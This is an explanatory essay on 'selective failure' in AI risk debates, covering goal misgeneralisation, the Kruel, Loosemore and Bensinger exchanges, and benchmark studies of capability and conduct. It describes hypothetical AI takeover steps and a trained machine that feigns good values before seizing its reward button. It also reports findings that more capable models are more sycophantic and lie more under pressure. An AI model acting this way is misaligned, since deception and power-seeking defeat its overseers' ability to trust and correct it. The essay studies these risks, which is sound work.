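# Selective failure in AI: competence in almost everything with one catastrophic flaw

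## What it means for an AI to fail in only one way

In debates about AI risk, a selective failure is one that affects few dimensions of a system's performance and leaves its general competence intact. Many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe depend on such a failure. They describe a system that can model the world, make plans and carry them out, perhaps better than any person, but goes wrong mainly in what it uses those abilities for. Some critics find this combination hard to believe, because engineers would have to get many difficult things right but fail at the one that matters most. Others think it is a fairly ordinary way for a machine to go wrong, and since about 2021 they have been able to cite experiments on small trained systems.

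### Three faulty cars

A thought experiment about self-driving cars shows what is strange about an AI that fails in only one way. Suppose a manufacturer sells three cars, each with a different fault. The first stops in the road and will not move again. The second swerves, brakes for no reason and speeds up into bends. The third keeps its passengers perfectly safe but, on every trip, causes as many casualties outside the car as it can.

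The stalled car and the erratic car have real counterparts. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes cars that brake hard for no obvious reason, and attributes the October 2021 crash of a driverless Pony.ai car to faulty software. Engineers' standard vocabulary for such faults comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A chart by Laprie lists "halt failures", where the service stops, next to "erratic failures". It also includes content failures, where the output arrives but is wrong, and separates signalled failures from unsignalled ones. The casualty-seeking car would presumably be classed as an unsignalled content failure with catastrophic consequences. A faulty altimeter might be classed the same way, because the label describes a system's output and not how much of the system has to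 be working to produce it.

Nearly everything in the casualty-seeking car has to work. Its sensors have to distinguish people from lampposts and parked vans. Its software has to predict where each person will be in two seconds, including those who see the car and run. It then has to find a path that reaches them without hitting anything solid enough to hurt the passengers, and steer, brake and accelerate accurately enough to follow that path. A blurred camera or a loose steering column would make the car hit fewer people. A safe car needs all the same abilities, including predicting where a child is about to step, but uses them to avoid people.

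The car even keeps its passengers safe, so the fault must lie in how much weight its choices give to people outside it. One wrong term in the cost function, the formula such a car uses to score possible manoeuvres, might be enough to cause this.

Real arguments about whom a car should protect are much milder than this thought experiment. Nautilus' *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* (2018) recalls a Mercedes-Benz executive's reported remark in 2016 that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. The company walked the statement back after harsh reactions. A car built on that remark would give bystanders less weight than passengers. Giving them no weight would be more extreme, and treating their deaths as a gain would be more extreme still. Worries about advanced AI mostly concern systems that give people no weight or too little, so the thought experiment is more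 extreme than it needs to be. But both involve a system whose skills are intact and whose goals contain one serious flaw.

### Capability, objective and the two conditions

A *dimension* here is one respect in which a system can do well or badly, such as perception, planning or regard for bystanders. Dimensions are different from physical or computational parts, so a fault in one part can affect many dimensions. A blown fuse, for example, can ruin a car's performance in every respect. In a system built from millions of learned numbers, a fault may also be spread across all of them and still affect only one dimension.

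Most of the debate depends on two terms, capability and objective. A system's *capability* is how well it can bring about results, whatever results it aims at. Its *objective* is what its choices in fact favour, whether the designers wrote that down or the system acquired it in training. Because this defines an objective by behaviour, we can ask about a car's objective without taking a view on whether the car has desires.

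In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues offer a way to tell a wrong objective from a missing capability by looking at a system's behaviour. They count among a model's capabilities anything it could do after some tuning, meaning a modest adjustment. The goals consistent with its behaviour are the capabilities it shows without tuning. So if a small adjustment would turn the casualty-seeking car into a safe one, the car was already capable of driving safely and lacked the right objective. If the engineers instead had to teach it to see pedestrians from scratch, the fault would be a missing capability.

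Two more terms concern where objectives and capabilities come from. A *learned system* is one whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from hand-written rules. For a self-driving car, the designers supply examples or a score for good driving, and a training procedure adjusts the system until it does well on them. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the system met during training. If a car learned to drive in a dry, sunny city, researchers would call a snowstorm "out of distribution" for it. Good performance inside the training distribution is evidence of good performance outside it, but doesn't guarantee it. The system may carry over everything it learned, nothing, or, in the case that matters here, its abilities but not its intended objective.

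A selective failure must affect few dimensions of a system's performance and leave the system generally competent. The casualty-seeking car meets both conditions. The stalled car fails the second, because a car that does not move is not competent at anything a car is for. The erratic car fails both, unless its bad spells are so rare and brief that it drives well the rest of the time.

Whether a failure meets the condition about few dimensions depends on how one lists the dimensions, and there is no official list. Regard for bystanders can count as one dimension, but someone could split it into regard for cyclists, for children, for people in wheelchairs and so on, and the same fault would then affect dozens. The condition about surviving competence is easier to check, because one can watch whether the system still gets from one side of town to the other. It is probably also more important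 to the arguments about catastrophe, since the casualty-seeking car is frightening because it can still do so much.

### Wrong objectives, rare inputs and missing skills

People use "it only fails in one way" to mean at least three different things, and arguments or experiments about one are often of little help in understanding the others.

A system can skilfully pursue the wrong objective. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gives the example of a self-driving car asked to get to the airport. If the car's choices depend only on speed, it will run red lights, make the passenger sick and hit people on the crossing whenever doing so saves a few seconds, even though it drives very well and has no mechanical fault. The institute cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that a system is likely to push a variable to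 an extreme if that variable is left out of what it optimises.

A system can also break down on rare inputs. An Uber self-driving car mistook a pedestrian dragging a bicycle across the road for another car, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI’s trolley problem can lead us to surprising conclusions* (2022). On the simplest reading, the software could cope with ordinary people on ordinary crossings but mislabelled an unusual combination. The car may be thoroughly incompetent in such situations while showing no sign of trouble outside them. A *trigger* is any rare input on which a system behaves differently from how it behaves elsewhere. That behaviour need not be a mistake. It could be skilled pursuit of a different goal, in which case the failure is of both kinds.

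The remaining possibility is a gap in one skill. A self-driving car might drive well in general but misread a police officer's hand signals every time, on quiet roads and busy ones. Such a gap can kill someone, but it is comparatively easy to find, because a tester who thinks of the skill need only try it once or twice. The car's other abilities also don't make the damage worse.

The casualty-seeking car has the wrong objective. It can handle the input, since it perceives the pedestrian correctly, and it has every skill that safe driving requires. Shah and colleagues make the same distinction in their definition of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained system keeps its skill in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The failure counts only if the system is capable of carrying out the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise, they would call it a failure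 of capability.

The right repair for a car depends on which kind of fault it has. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) considers a system that plans with a transition model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a reward model, which scores the results. Better predictions should make incompetent behaviour in new situations less common. But if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions can make matters worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong result. Sharper sensors would probably help the erratic car, but they would certainly make the casualty-seeking one deadlier. A developer who knows only that a system sometimes fails can't tell whether making it generally more capable will reduce the harm or increase it.

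Real cases are less clear-cut than the example of the cars. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) accepts the distinction in principle but warns that it is often hard to apply, because outside the laboratory a wrong goal will often lead to a failure of capability as well. Poor capability can also lead to bad goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies agents that generate their own targets and plan how to reach them, distinguishes the validity of the targets from the agent's competence in reaching them. It notes that judging a target also takes competence, since the agent has to estimate whether and how it can reach it. An agent that makes fewer mistakes in these estimates improves at both choosing targets and reaching them. Some bad objectives are therefore partly the result of poor skill, and one would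 expect those to diminish as systems improve, but better judgement about what is reachable would not correct the casualty-seeking car's fault.

### Why catastrophe arguments need a competent failure

People notice a system that fails at everything. A stalled car blocks the road, and an erratic one alarms its passengers within minutes. Either can kill, and a software update that stalled every car in a city at once would be a serious emergency. But the harm is roughly proportional to how long it takes someone to tow the car or withdraw the update, because a generally broken system doesn't work to prolong the damage, spread it or get around the people trying to stop it.

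Competence removes that limit. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues contrast agents that keep their abilities in unfamiliar situations but pursue the wrong goal with agents that fail to do anything sensible there. They suggest that the capable agents might be more dangerous, since an agent can use its capabilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states". A car has limited scope for this. The arguments about catastrophe concern systems with far more, such as one that can write software, move money and persuade people.

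Averages are also a poor guide to this kind of fault. The World Economic Forum article cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that self-driving cars will save lives even if they are only 10 per cent safer than human drivers. An average is a sensible measure of ordinary errors, which are scattered across many trips and cars. It is less useful for a hidden flaw shared by every copy of a system, because the flaw doesn't affect the accident statistics until it causes many accidents at once.

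Some accounts of AI catastrophe don't depend on selective failure. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks to society from AI, includes deliberate misuse, where the system may do exactly what its user asks, and harms that arise when many AI systems interact in ways nobody anticipated. Someone could think selective failure very unlikely and still worry about both. Selective failure is necessary only to accounts in which a capable system, built by well-meaning people, uses its abilities for an end they never intended.

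*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI systems, treats experiments on goal misgeneralisation as the most direct empirical evidence that goals can emerge in a system unprompted. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is more reserved, concluding that nobody could yet show conclusively that the systems in these examples had learned a different goal rather than merely behaving as if they had. The review also offers some reassurance. To the extent that a badly wrong goal makes a system less capable, the system will perform poorly and its developers are unlikely to deploy it. The danger is then confined to faults that don't reduce the system's skill, and people who disagree about selective failure disagree mostly about how many of those there are.

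## Is a single, well-aimed failure too improbable?

One reason to expect few such faults is that a dangerous system has to get so much else right. Alexander Kruel, a blogger who wrote as XiXiDu, made this argument in 2013 in a long online exchange with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Kruel thought AI would very likely lead to catastrophic events and would be extremely dangerous in the hands of malicious people. But he rejected the idea of a "dumb superintelligence", a machine that its builders meant to be helpful and that turns out brilliant at everything except being helpful.

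### Kruel's argument from N successes

If an AI takes over the world and nobody meant it to, its builders must have made a mistake. But taking over the world is hard, and the AI would have to solve at least N difficult problems along the way. These might include breaking into guarded computers, raising money, predicting what its opponents will do and hiding its plans from them. Kruel held that machines don't get abilities like these by accident, because the unintended effects of a design are chaotic and wouldn't produce all N of them. On this view, each ability is a success for the builders, who intended the machine to have it. They succeeded N times and failed once, and that one failure led the machine to use all those abilities against them. Kruel asked whether people are more likely to build that machine than one that bungles its takeover because it has other flaws too.

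Kruel used autocorrect as an illustration. Phones sometimes replace an innocent word with an embarrassing one, and a machine that made similar mistakes while breaking into a bank would soon fail. Engineers who had removed such mistakes from every task a takeover requires would be very good at making machines do what they intend. Kruel thought it would be odd if they failed only when giving the machine its purpose.

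Kruel also thought that selective stupidity would take extra work. General intelligence includes the ability to turn a vague instruction into an exact one. Someone who asks a machine for a chair rarely specifies the seat height or type of wood, so the machine must choose sensibly. If it can't, he argued, it will either do nothing or search through possible chairs forever. A machine that could fill such gaps everywhere except in its own instructions would need a designer to isolate those instructions from the rest of its intelligence. He concluded that almost all dangerous AIs would be ones that malicious people had deliberately made dangerous.

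He also argued that a machine can't overpower humanity if it is no better than people at preventing errors. To build a better one, he said, people would first have to become much better at preventing errors, and by then they would be unlikely to destroy themselves by mistake. This argument seems weaker because, as commenters pointed out at the time, fallible people already build tools that catch particular kinds of error better than they do. And a tool that proves a program matches its specification won't catch mistakes in the specification.

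Kruel then compared how ordinary software fails with how AI fails in the catastrophe stories. Ordinary software crashes, freezes or halts, and a driverless car that goes wrong usually stops or hits something. The general AI in the stories "works perfectly well", even superhumanly well, except that it destroys everything its builders value. Ordinary software also stays within the memory and running time its programmers allow it, whereas the imagined AI always escapes those limits. Kruel asked why a general AI should fail so differently from every other program. The computer scientist Alan Bundy similarly argued in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2016) that the threat comes from machines that are too dumb, and that such machines endanger individual people but not humanity.

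The comparison is a little misleading, though, because ordinary software often does the wrong thing without crashing. One commenter gave the example of a spreadsheet with a tiny arithmetic error, which runs smoothly and prints wrong answers. Another recalled that George Dantzig, a pioneer of mathematical optimisation, tried to have a computer design him a weight-loss diet and got one that included 500 gallons of vinegar. The computer had correctly solved the problem as Dantzig had written it. We may think of software failures mainly as crashes partly because crashes are easy to notice.

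Kruel's challenge about timing is harder to answer. Each generation of software has been better than the last at understanding what people mean and at doing it, and the next will presumably be better still. Yet in the stories, software eventually becomes superhumanly good at understanding what people mean and catastrophically worse than all its predecessors at doing it. Kruel asked at which generation software would stop doing what people mean, and why then. He expected his opponents to answer that a "seed AI", a fairly simple program that can improve itself, would jump to superintelligence very quickly. He said he would agree with them about the risks if he thought such a jump was possible, but he didn't.

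### Loosemore's doctrine of logical infallibility

Kruel's argument is about odds, but Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, went further and argued that the catastrophe stories are incoherent. The title of his paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014), comes from a scenario in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip. In a version that MIRI published, the machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this as the route to universal happiness, and Loosemore saw no reason to call a machine that proposed it superintelligent.

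Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had made a similar complaint in 2006 about an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known theorist. Yudkowsky had imagined a neural network that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people. A powerful AI built around that network might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because the network would classify them as happy people. Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. In an earlier piece, Loosemore had said much the same about the drip, arguing that an AI confused enough about the world to read "maximise human pleasure" in such a twisted way would never have become powerful.

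In his 2014 paper, Loosemore tries to identify the confusion exactly. He claims that the stories depend on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which a system that has reached a conclusion can't consider that its own reasoning went wrong, even when it meets strong evidence that it did. But a superintelligent machine would know a good deal about its own fallibility. It would know that many of its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that limited computing time forces it to cut searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where a search stopped. Loosemore argues that if its programmers told it the drip plan came from a design error, the story would work only if the machine answered "I don't care". It would then be acting as if its reasoning were infallible while knowing that it isn't, and he found it incredible that an intelligent system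 could tolerate that contradiction.

He blamed the stories on a picture of AI in which a system reasons with explicit logical statements and a separate module scores outcomes and seeks the highest score. In his preferred alternative, "swarm relaxation", many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Goals in such a system would be spread across the same network as everything else, so no single badly written line could ruin them. He noted that nobody had built a human-level AI of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences already existed, in the form of humans. He predicted that a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as the safer kind.

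Loosemore later said his complaint was that the stories make a machine grossly incoherent in one domain, its treatment of human wishes, and in no other. He thought anyone who believed in such a machine had to show how it was possible. People had misread him, he said, as arguing only that a machine too dumb to understand "be friendly" is too dumb to be dangerous. His actual objection is close to Kruel's.

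*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that machine intelligence doesn't lie on a single scale, and that we should expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious. On this view, such an error would not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. If that's right, failing one of Loosemore's tests doesn't settle how the AI would do on the others. But it doesn't follow that the failure would concern human wishes or last long enough to matter.

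### Bensinger's replies

Bensinger argued that both critics had mistaken a difference in aims for a failure of understanding. He told a story about a person who wishes for a genie to fulfil all their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. Nobody built the genie to be cruel, and if it was a superintelligence, it was smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it. But it might have understood the wish perfectly and not cared about it.

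A commenter in the same discussion gave a more everyday example. A program uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a tennis ball so that it can move a racket and hit the ball back. When the programmers run it, the racket dodges the ball every time. The program must be calculating the path very well, because otherwise the racket would sometimes hit the ball by accident. Someone has inserted a wrong instruction that makes the program avoid the ball. The programmers have a mistaken belief about what the program will do, but the program has none about the ball.

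The same distinction weakens the charge of logical infallibility. The nanny can accept that its programmers made a mistake and can predict their horror in detail. But if its objective gives weight only to brain chemistry, their horror gives it no reason to stop. MIRI's technical agenda, as Barnett (2023) quotes it in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, compares this to the way people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not come to find contraceptives abhorrent.

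Loosemore answered this with the example of a robot gardener. Its goal is to pick strawberries, and its planning system concludes with certainty that it should use a flamethrower. The robot knows everything about strawberries, including that the flamethrower would burn them to charcoal, so Loosemore argued that it would surely notice its planner had malfunctioned. It probably would, because burning the strawberries defeats the robot's own goal, which gives any competent planner a reason to reject the flamethrower. The nanny's planner lacks that reason, since the drip achieves the nanny's goal as written.

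Whether the nanny would correct itself depends largely on how its parts are connected. If the same machinery interprets human wishes and chooses actions, then understanding the wishes well should improve the actions. If a separate part sets the goals, nothing guarantees that the understanding will affect them. A commenter compared the second case to an AI whose programmers had forced it to use faulty built-in arithmetic. It would check every sum with the same faulty arithmetic and find no error. Loosemore tended to assume the connected design and his opponents the separate one, and each side's conclusion follows reasonably well from its assumption.

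Bensinger also objected to treating "working as intended" as all or nothing. Every device that has failed to work as intended has still had some of the properties its makers intended. An AI can likewise fail in some ways without failing in every way, and Bensinger thought small errors would destroy good values much more easily than they would destroy intelligence. A slightly worse planner still gets most things done, but an objective that omits one thing people care about might, if a powerful system pursues it, lead to a future without that thing. This difference between values and intelligence is an important premise for his side, and he asserted it more than he demonstrated it.

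He gave three reasons for expecting capability to arrive before anyone knows how to give a machine good values. First, far more people were working on capability, and he saw no reason to expect them all to change course at once. Second, intelligence is useful for nearly every goal while being good to people is useful for hardly any, so short-sighted developers would want intelligence more. Third, a machine with slightly defective goals would have a reason to preserve its intelligence but little reason to preserve its kindness.

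His remaining reason was that moral improvement gets less reliable feedback than programming does. A slightly better programmer can write a still better one, and it's quickly clear whether a program runs, so a clumsy start can lead to steady progress. Moral improvement is harder to reward, since somebody has to know the right answer first. Bensinger thought a half-good machine that edited its own values was at least as likely to get worse as to get better. This reason bears most directly on Kruel's count of N successes, because it implies that builders can get many of those successes easily by trial and error, but not the last one. The argument is weaker if people judge conduct well, though, and a person who couldn't write down the rules of decent behaviour may still recognise an indecent act at once.

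Asked which generation of software would stop doing what people mean, Bensinger's side denied that any program had ever cared what people mean. Software does what its users want because programmers test and revise each function until it does, and this can continue as long as people can spot and correct what they dislike. Yudkowsky's AI, for example, seems to work well throughout its development and causes disaster only once it is smarter than its programmers. Another commenter described a machine that people train by pressing a reward button. It behaves well while it can't outwit them, then has a reason to pretend that the training made it good, and finally seizes the button. On this account, the software's objective was wrong from the start, and only the system's options change. This answers Kruel's challenge without a sudden jump in intelligence, but the flaw must stay hidden or harmless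 through many earlier generations, and Kruel expected people to notice it in that time.

### The odds with 20 dimensions

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see what Kruel's argument assumes. Suppose a system has 20 dimensions, of which 19 are skills and one is regard for people. Suppose also that each fails with probability 0.1 and that the failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. These figures are invented, but they give his argument a fair chance. If regard for people has failed, the probability that all 19 skills work is

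0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14.

So about six times out of seven, a system with this flaw also has at least one faulty skill. The more skills a takeover needs, the less likely it is that all of them work. If it needed 99, the probability would be about 3 in 100,000.

Now suppose the developers test the system before they release it, and repair 95 per cent of the faults in its 19 skills. Each skill then fails with probability 0.005, and the probability that all of them work is

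0.995¹⁹ ≈ 0.91.

A system with the flaw is now very likely to be competent in everything else. Even if the developers repaired only two-thirds of the faults, the probability would still be about 0.53. With 99 skills and 95 per cent of faults repaired, it would be about 0.61.

Testers could also find and fix the flaw in the system's regard for people. Without any testing, the probability that a system has the flaw and 19 working skills is 0.1 × 0.14, or about 1.4 per cent. If testers catch 95 per cent of faults in the skills but none in regard for people, the probability rises to about 9 per cent. If they catch 95 per cent of both, it falls to about 0.5 per cent. Testing therefore makes the dangerous combination more common only if testers find faults in skills much more easily than faults in regard for people. There is reason to expect this, because a lack of skill tends to show in ordinary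 use, but how well tests can find a hidden flaw is a large, separate question.

Developers can also select a competent system instead of repairing a flawed one. A company could build one prototype after another, scrap any with a faulty skill and sell the first that has all 19 skills working. At the original odds, this would take about seven attempts on average. If the dimensions are independent, the system it sells would still have a 0.1 probability of lacking regard for people, because the company never checked for it. Kruel calculates how likely a flawed system is to be competent, but anyone worried about the product on sale already knows that it is competent and wants to know how likely it is to be flawed.

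The result is just as sensitive to the assumption of independence. Suppose the 19 skills either all work or all fail, because they draw on the same general ability, while regard for people remains independent of them. The probability that all the skills work is then 0.9, even without testing. Suppose instead that regard for people also depends on that ability, so that a system without it fails at everything. The probability that such a system's skills all work is then zero. Kruel's argument therefore holds only if skills are not so closely linked that they all succeed together, and if testing has not already removed the incompetent systems. A critic who expects good values to come with intelligence would have a stronger argument, but it would be based on a link between values and skills, not on the number of things that have to go right.

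*The bullseye framework*, a more recent case against AI doom, depends on the same assumption. It argues that an agent would have to be close to the best in every relevant area to conquer the world, and that this is extremely unlikely because it is extremely unlikely for a human. A commenter replied that improvements in general-purpose AI are highly correlated. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything where there was room to improve. Measuring how abilities vary across many models can test this reply more thoroughly than comparing two.

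Counting each ability as a separate success for the builders is also a problem, because the developers of a learned system build one training procedure. That procedure may produce thousands of abilities, including some they never planned. Bensinger made a similar point about seed AI, whose builders would only need to make it good at programming and could leave the other problems to it. Kruel was probably right that people rarely produce competence by accident, but they can produce a great deal of it with one deliberate success.

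### From hand-written goals to language models

Kruel, Loosemore and Bensinger were mostly arguing about machines whose goals a programmer writes by hand, but the AI industry went on to build language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers train these models further on people's judgements of their answers, and ask for what they want in ordinary sentences. By 2023 the models were doing what users meant, not just what they typed, often enough to reopen the argument.

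Barnett argued that MIRI's members should now consider the problem somewhat easier than they had said. He added that they never claimed an AI would be unable to understand human values. But they had described two difficulties. One was obtaining an explicit function that ranks outcomes roughly as people do, and the other was making an AI care about it. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones in conversation nearly as well as an average person. Barnett took this as progress on the first difficulty, though he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

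He also disputed the usual reading of Bensinger's essay, whose slogan is that the genie knows but doesn't care. On his interpretation, the genie cares a great deal about the objective its programmers wrote and pursues it exactly, but doesn't care what they meant. That is a warning about hand-written objectives, and it isn't obvious how it applies to a system without one. One commenter concluded that the essay shows only that an AI might not care what people mean, and gives no reason to think this is likely for language models.

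MIRI's members replied that the main difficulty had always been directing a powerful mind at any chosen goal, and that choosing the goal was the smaller part. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in science generally, and that this changed some of their models. Some of the remaining disagreement may be about what "human values" means. GPT-4 can report much of what people say they value when asked, but neither it nor anyone else can look up what people would want after long and ideal reflection.

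The order in which a system acquires its knowledge and its goals may matter more than this. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (Herd, 2023) starts from a debate in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed an AI that eliminates humanity to fix climate change. Mitchell called it a fallacy to suppose that a machine could be smarter than people in all respects and still lack any common-sense understanding of why they made the request. Herd agrees with Bensinger that understanding a request doesn't make a system want to fulfil it, but thinks the early theorists dismissed understanding too quickly. They expected an AI to improve so suddenly that its makers would have to set its goals before it learned anything, and so before it could help them say what they meant. Present-day networks improve fairly predictably, so developers can stop training partway, when a model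 already understands a good deal about human values but isn't yet dangerous, and use that understanding to specify its goals.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback already works a little like this. People compare a model's answers, and further training favours the ones they prefer. A limited set of judgements has a broad effect because the model has concepts such as politeness and harm, and the training only has to point to them. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, the model itself judges answers against written principles, and developers train it on those judgements. Loosemore's suggestion that one part of a system could check and correct another has therefore proved practical, but it is less clear how far it will go. Herd expected such methods to give only a loose initial match with human values, and left open whether the match would survive further learning, unfamiliar situations or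 a system's changes to itself.

The philosopher Ben Garfinkel had a different objection to the older arguments. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he objects that the toy examples assume human preferences are hard to teach a machine because they are subtle and hard to state. Machines have learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, yet nobody can state exactly how to do either. This is a good objection to the idea that an objective must be crude because people can't write it down, but it is less effective against the tennis program, where the problem wasn't subtlety.

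In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Joe Carlsmith points out that models must learn what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, because their training begins with so much human writing. He takes this as some reason to doubt that the models' motives will be as alien as the book suggests, but grants that a system can know what honesty is without being motivated by it.

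How reassuring this is probably depends on where a model's skills come from. A model that learns its skills mainly from human writing also learns a great deal about which uses of them people accept. If developers then train it by trial and error to get results, it can gain skills that nobody demonstrated, and the results may not show whether people would approve of its methods.

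## Do abilities and values rise and fall together?

Kruel's argument counts each ability as a separate success, and the calculation with 20 dimensions showed how much the result depends on that assumption. Researchers can measure whether language models' abilities vary separately, because developers have released hundreds of models, many of which have been scored on the same tests. If models that do well at mathematics are more likely than others to do well at programming, for example, those abilities are not independent. Researchers can compare ability with good conduct in the same way, but those results are much messier.

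### One dimension behind most test scores

The usual tool is principal component analysis. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each *benchmark*, a standard test that produces a score. If there are 12 benchmarks, scaled so that scores vary equally on each, the *first principal component* is the weighted sum of the 12 columns that spreads the models out most. Each later component does the same with the variation that the earlier ones leave over. If the benchmarks were unrelated, each component would account for about a twelfth of the variation, or 8 per cent, whereas the first would account for all of it if the benchmarks all measured the same thing perfectly.

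A *correlation* runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two scores have no tendency to rise or fall together. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

With a dozen or more benchmarks, that share is not far from the correlation itself.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and performance in several languages. The first principal component of these scores accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together for about 97 per cent. Within each family, a model's position on the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power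 used to train it.

Later collections show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks to a single factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used July 2026 data from a public leaderboard, covering 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of those benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of software tools. The first component still accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, found a lower share, about half, in the patchier data behind the group's own capability index. But subject matter made little difference to how well tests agreed. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives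 a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests of different kinds.

For comparison, the first component of human intelligence tests typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, which pushes the correlations up, so a higher figure for models doesn't by itself show that they are more uniform than people. Giving the same tests to a mixed group of six-year-olds and adults would also produce one very strong factor. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of text, and that developers aim at benchmarks they already know.

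Zhu tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. The leading factor's share of the variation shared across benchmarks then fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of that fall is very uncertain, but one factor still dominated. Krakauer thinks this factor has been weakening since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. He may be right, but the estimate for the latest period comes from only four models.

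It is still unclear why one factor dominates. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes separate work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The "Claudiness" of the title is a small second component on which Anthropic's Claude models score high. Models that score high on it tend to be strong at multi-step computer tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

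Both worlds weaken the argument from N successes, because both produce broadly competent systems. Skills in language models seem closer to the case where all 19 work or fail together than to the case where each works or fails independently. But the two worlds have different implications for conduct. In the contingent world, a dimension improves only if somebody works on it, so regard for people would lag wherever customers and tests didn't reward it. In the deep world, regard for people might improve along with everything else, if it depends on the same underlying ability.

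### Does world takeover need the best of everything?

The bullseye argument against AI doom also depends on skills being fairly separate. Its author, a computational physicist, thinks "idiot savant" AIs are likely because developers remove the flaws that hurt a system at its job and leave the rest, much as Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories never spoiled his chess. But developers don't train a system to conquer the planet, so it should be especially prone to flaws when it tries. One defender of the argument said that, to succeed, the system would have to beat 99.9 per cent of workers, human and AI, in every relevant area, which might include strategy, persuasion, cybersecurity, engineering and running large organisations.

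Companies train for these skills, and the general factor supports the reply that they improve together. As a rough calculation, suppose ability in each area follows a bell curve, and a system is in the top thousandth in one area. If the areas are independent, its chance of being in the top thousandth in another is one in a thousand. With a correlation of 0.8, about the average on Zhu's leaderboard, the chance is roughly one in four. Requiring that level in several areas at once is therefore still demanding, but not absurd.

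The defender replied that human abilities are correlated too, yet specialists still win in most fields, and that an AI trying to take over would face other AIs as well as people. I think this is the better form of the bullseye argument.

The general factor makes an all-round capable system likely, but such a system could still have equals. If all models improve together, no single one pulls ahead of the rest.

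### Knowing what is right and doing it

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety scores also follow the general factor. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks, and measured how closely scores on various safety benchmarks tracked it. Scores on tests of moral knowledge tracked it closely, as did scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Scores on tests of behaviour did not rise with capability. More capable models were more sycophantic, meaning they more often told users what they seemed to want to hear, and they tended to do worse on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures harmful and power-seeking choices. Ren and colleagues suggested that knowledge of ethics may be a capability while the tendency to act on it is separate,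 though they warned against relying on that distinction without measuring each case.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates the two more cleanly. Its researchers first put a model in a situation that rewards lying, such as drafting a press statement for an organisation with something to hide. They then remove the pressure and ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms to find out what the model believes. If its statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answers, they count it as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute had more accurate beliefs but lied more.

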